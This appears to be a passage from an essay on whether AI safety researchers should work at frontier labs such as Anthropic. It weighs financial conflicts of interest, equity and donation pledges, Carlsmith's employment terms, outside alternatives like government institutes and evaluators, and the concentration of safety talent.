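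The best evidence that interests distort judgement comes from outside AI. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. They read the same testimony and guessed how much a real judge had awarded, and they received a small payment if their guess was accurate. Plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than defendants' when the students knew their roles before reading, but only about $7,000 higher when they learned them afterwards. The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so neither prior beliefs nor better information could explain the difference.

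Research on medicines supports the same conclusion. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions, though companies may also sponsor studies of the products most likely to work. Neither finding shows how much a lab job changes an employee's estimate of AI risk, but together they make it hard to believe that shares worth millions have no effect on anybody.

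Some lab employees, such as Evan Hubinger, clearly remain worried about AI risk, so working at a lab does not inevitably make people less concerned. It is harder to tell from their example whether lab jobs make people slower to act on their fears.

### Precautions, and the terms Carlsmith agreed

Like Expert 4, 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to stay in touch with people who worry about AI risk, and warns them against talking only to people who depend financially on the company's success. It suggests that a researcher might spend some of her working time with an outside safety group.

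The simplest way to stay able to quit is to save part of the salary. An employee who saves half her take-home pay can live for a year without work for every year she spends at the lab. A mortgage that only a lab salary can cover makes it much harder to leave for a job in government.

Carlsmith often writes for the public, so he took some of his precautions before he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He needs the company's approval only for writing specifically about his work there, such as his contribution to Claude's constitution. He can publish freely on everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI.

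These terms protect Carlsmith's right to disagree with Anthropic about AI risk in general, but they give less protection to the writing that only he could do. For example, he would need the company's permission to publish an essay arguing that it was handling Claude's constitution badly. The informal updates give nobody a veto, but a writer may soften a draft if he knows colleagues are expecting it. Carlsmith acknowledges that such social pressure may remain.

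He had also published many of his views on AI before he joined, so readers can check later whether they have changed. He plans to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of opinions, but he declines to promise that his own will not move towards his colleagues'. That seems reasonable, since refusing to learn from them would be a poor protection against bias. In his announcement, he wrote that he believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. It would be worth checking in a few years whether that is still true.

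### Whether safety staff should hold shares

When Carlsmith published these plans, a critic objected to his intention to accept shares. The critic thought someone who might have to judge whether further training was safe should not stand to lose a huge sum by saying it wasn't.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but he did not want to turn down so much money casually. He could give some of it away, and it would let him support his family, pay for his own projects and choose future jobs freely. He openly weighed his own interests as well as the world's. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

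Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, could not recall ever thinking about the shares' value while arguing for something that would cost the company money. This employee thought friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know were much stronger sources of bias. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The lawsuit experiment supports this reply, because the students in it were biased even though they would have earned more by being accurate.

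Others discussed how owning shares in a lab affects an employee's credibility. Colleagues may listen more closely to someone who can say that a pause would hurt her finances as much as theirs. Outsiders often dismiss warnings from lab staff as advertising, so they may have more trust in someone with no financial stake.

A lab could avoid much of the problem by paying safety staff the same amount in cash. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff simply accepted less, researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities roles instead. But even equal pay in cash could end up worth far less than the equity. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. Part of that rise reflects new shares, but an employee who had chosen cash would still have missed most of the gain, including any part she meant to donate.

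### Where else she could work

The main alternatives differ in who can put pressure on their staff, and in what the staff can see.

| Employer | Gain in independence | What the employee gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No commercial interest in a release, and a direct line to officials | Most of a lab salary, and access to models except by agreement with the labs |
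| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Freedom to publish results that embarrass a lab, within the terms of access | Control over which models they can test, and when |
| Non-profit research groups and think tanks, such as Redwood Research and GovAI | Freedom to choose questions that no company would pay for | Inside information, large experiments and secure funding |
| Universities | Freedom to publish, and the protection of tenure for some | Computing power, and a great deal of pay |
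| Advocacy groups | Freedom to campaign for binding limits on every lab | Almost all technical access, though they need less of it |

Frontier labs pay far more than governments. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs with packages of £65,000 to £145,000 a year. OpenAI's British staff received about $3.1 million each on average that year, roughly sixteen times the top of that range. In the United States, one commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. An employee who can live comfortably on a government salary may not mind the gap, but 80,000 Hours notes that it makes it harder for governments to recruit.

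The gap in computing power is probably larger. Researchers across Britain share the country's most powerful AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 chips. Three months later, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google for up to a million chips. An academic can study small models with a few chips, but nobody outside a lab can train a frontier model to see how a safety method works at that scale.

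For the engineer offered a job building tests for dangerous capabilities, the closest substitutes are the institutes and evaluators, which also build such tests. Labs have let the British institute examine models before release. METR has not accepted payment from labs for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in also depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which later fired METR's main technical contact. Outside evaluators can report unfavorable results, but a lab may be able to prevent them from finding any by withholding access or cooperation.

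A safety researcher's choice between working inside a lab and outside one depends partly on why labs might release dangerous models. If the labs would act on good tests but lack people to build them, she will do more good inside. If the tests already exist but executives tend to discount the results, her findings may be worth more coming from outside, even if she has less time with the model.

People who work outside the labs may still depend on governments or donors. The British and American governments both took the word "safety" out of their AI institutes' names in 2025, and a government can change an institute's priorities before its researchers can find other jobs. Advocacy groups depend on donors, who may include the labs. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A campaigner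 there can press for regulation but may find it awkward to criticise Anthropic.

The order in which someone takes these jobs matters too, since owning lab shares can count against her if she later seeks work with a government or an evaluator. Some people have still made the move. Two of the people who developed RLHF at OpenAI went on to government institutes, Paul Christiano in the United States and Geoffrey Irving in Britain, and Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI. People who start outside the labs avoid this problem but may understand less about how labs work.

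### Whether Anthropic takes too much of the talent

When a specialist leaves an institute for a lab, the institute becomes less able to check the lab. Carlsmith lists several ways that concentrating safety-minded people at Anthropic could do harm. They may come to think alike, become reluctant to criticise the company, and make work elsewhere seem less prestigious. They might also have done more good if they had spread out, and a single failure at Anthropic could waste much of the field's effort. He thinks the concentration also has some benefits, such as more colleagues who share one's interests.

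By Glass.ai's disputed count, nearly a third of the safety staff at four labs worked for Anthropic, even before it moved more employees into that work in late 2026. The count leaves out institutes, non-profits and universities, so it doesn't show what share of the field Anthropic employs. It also doesn't show where the company's safety staff came from, which matters because moving an engineer from pretraining to alignment adds to the supply of safety researchers, whereas hiring a researcher from METR does not.

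Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, who both came from the same grant-maker, are among the best-known people to join Anthropic from outside organisations. A few prominent cases cannot establish a trend, especially when Christiano, Irving and Barnes left labs for outside organisations. Data from training programmes for new safety researchers would be better evidence, but the public figures do not clearly show how many graduates go to each lab. A useful count would follow every graduate for several years, since some may spend a year at a non-profit before joining a lab.

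Without such data, the argument has to rest on how much one more person adds. If a ten-person evaluation team loses its only specialist in biological weapons, it may have to stop that work. The same specialist would probably make much less difference at Anthropic, which already has a large team and can hire someone else. This is a reason for her to stay where she is even if she thinks Anthropic is the best of the labs. The reason is weaker for work that nobody could do elsewhere, such as Carlsmith's on Claude's constitution.

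### Donations from lab pay and shares

A lab employee may also reduce risk by giving money away, as William MacAskill's Sophie did with her salary. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion.

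At the closing price on 23 November, the two sums total about $70 billion. That is eight or nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts at more than $8 billion. Little of the money has reached a charity yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Others may use donor-advised funds, which hold gifts until the donor recommends a recipient and set no deadline for doing so. Shareholders bear the cost of the company's contribution, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes as a surprise in the figures shown to investors.

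The founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are much less certain than employees' binding pledges.

These totals are a poor guide to what a new recruit could give. According to one employee, early staff can have up to half of their shares matched three to one, and later staff up to a quarter matched one to one. If each had $1 million in shares and gave the most that would be matched, an early employee would direct $2 million to charity ($500,000 of her own and $1.5 million from the company), and a later one would direct $500,000. TechCrunch's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the pledged value came from people with the three-to-one match. New recruits also receive shares at a price that already reflects most of Anthropic's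 success.

Her counterfactual contribution is even smaller, because her replacement might also donate. She would differ from her replacement in her choice of cause. Interviews by TechCrunch suggest that much of the money will go to organisations linked to effective altruism and to AI safety research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare, so the share that reduces AI risk could be much smaller than the total. The organisations that receive that share will need good people to spend it well, and Anthropic is competing to hire the same people.

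Employees whose company restricts trading of their shares also need its permission to donate them. OpenAI held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, but CNBC's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity* reported in May 2025 that management had repeatedly put off another. Experts told CNBC that, because of taxes, a charity can receive up to 40% more from a gift of shares than from cash. OpenAI opened a new round that November, about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Someone who joined in 2023 in order to give might have had to wait two years, during which safety groups could have used the money.

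A promise to donate does not remove the conflict of interest either. An employee who intends to give her shares to AI safety groups no longer profits personally when the share price rises, but she has an altruistic reason to want it high, because the value of her gift depends on it.

The gifts could give organisations outside the labs the same conflict of interest. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that they tend to "reorient their programs toward where the money is". Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, but that non-profit still gains when Anthropic does. An evaluator that relied on Anthropic's staff for most of its budget would have a similar interest, and might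 hesitate to publish a report that damaged Anthropic in the month before those employees could give away their shares.
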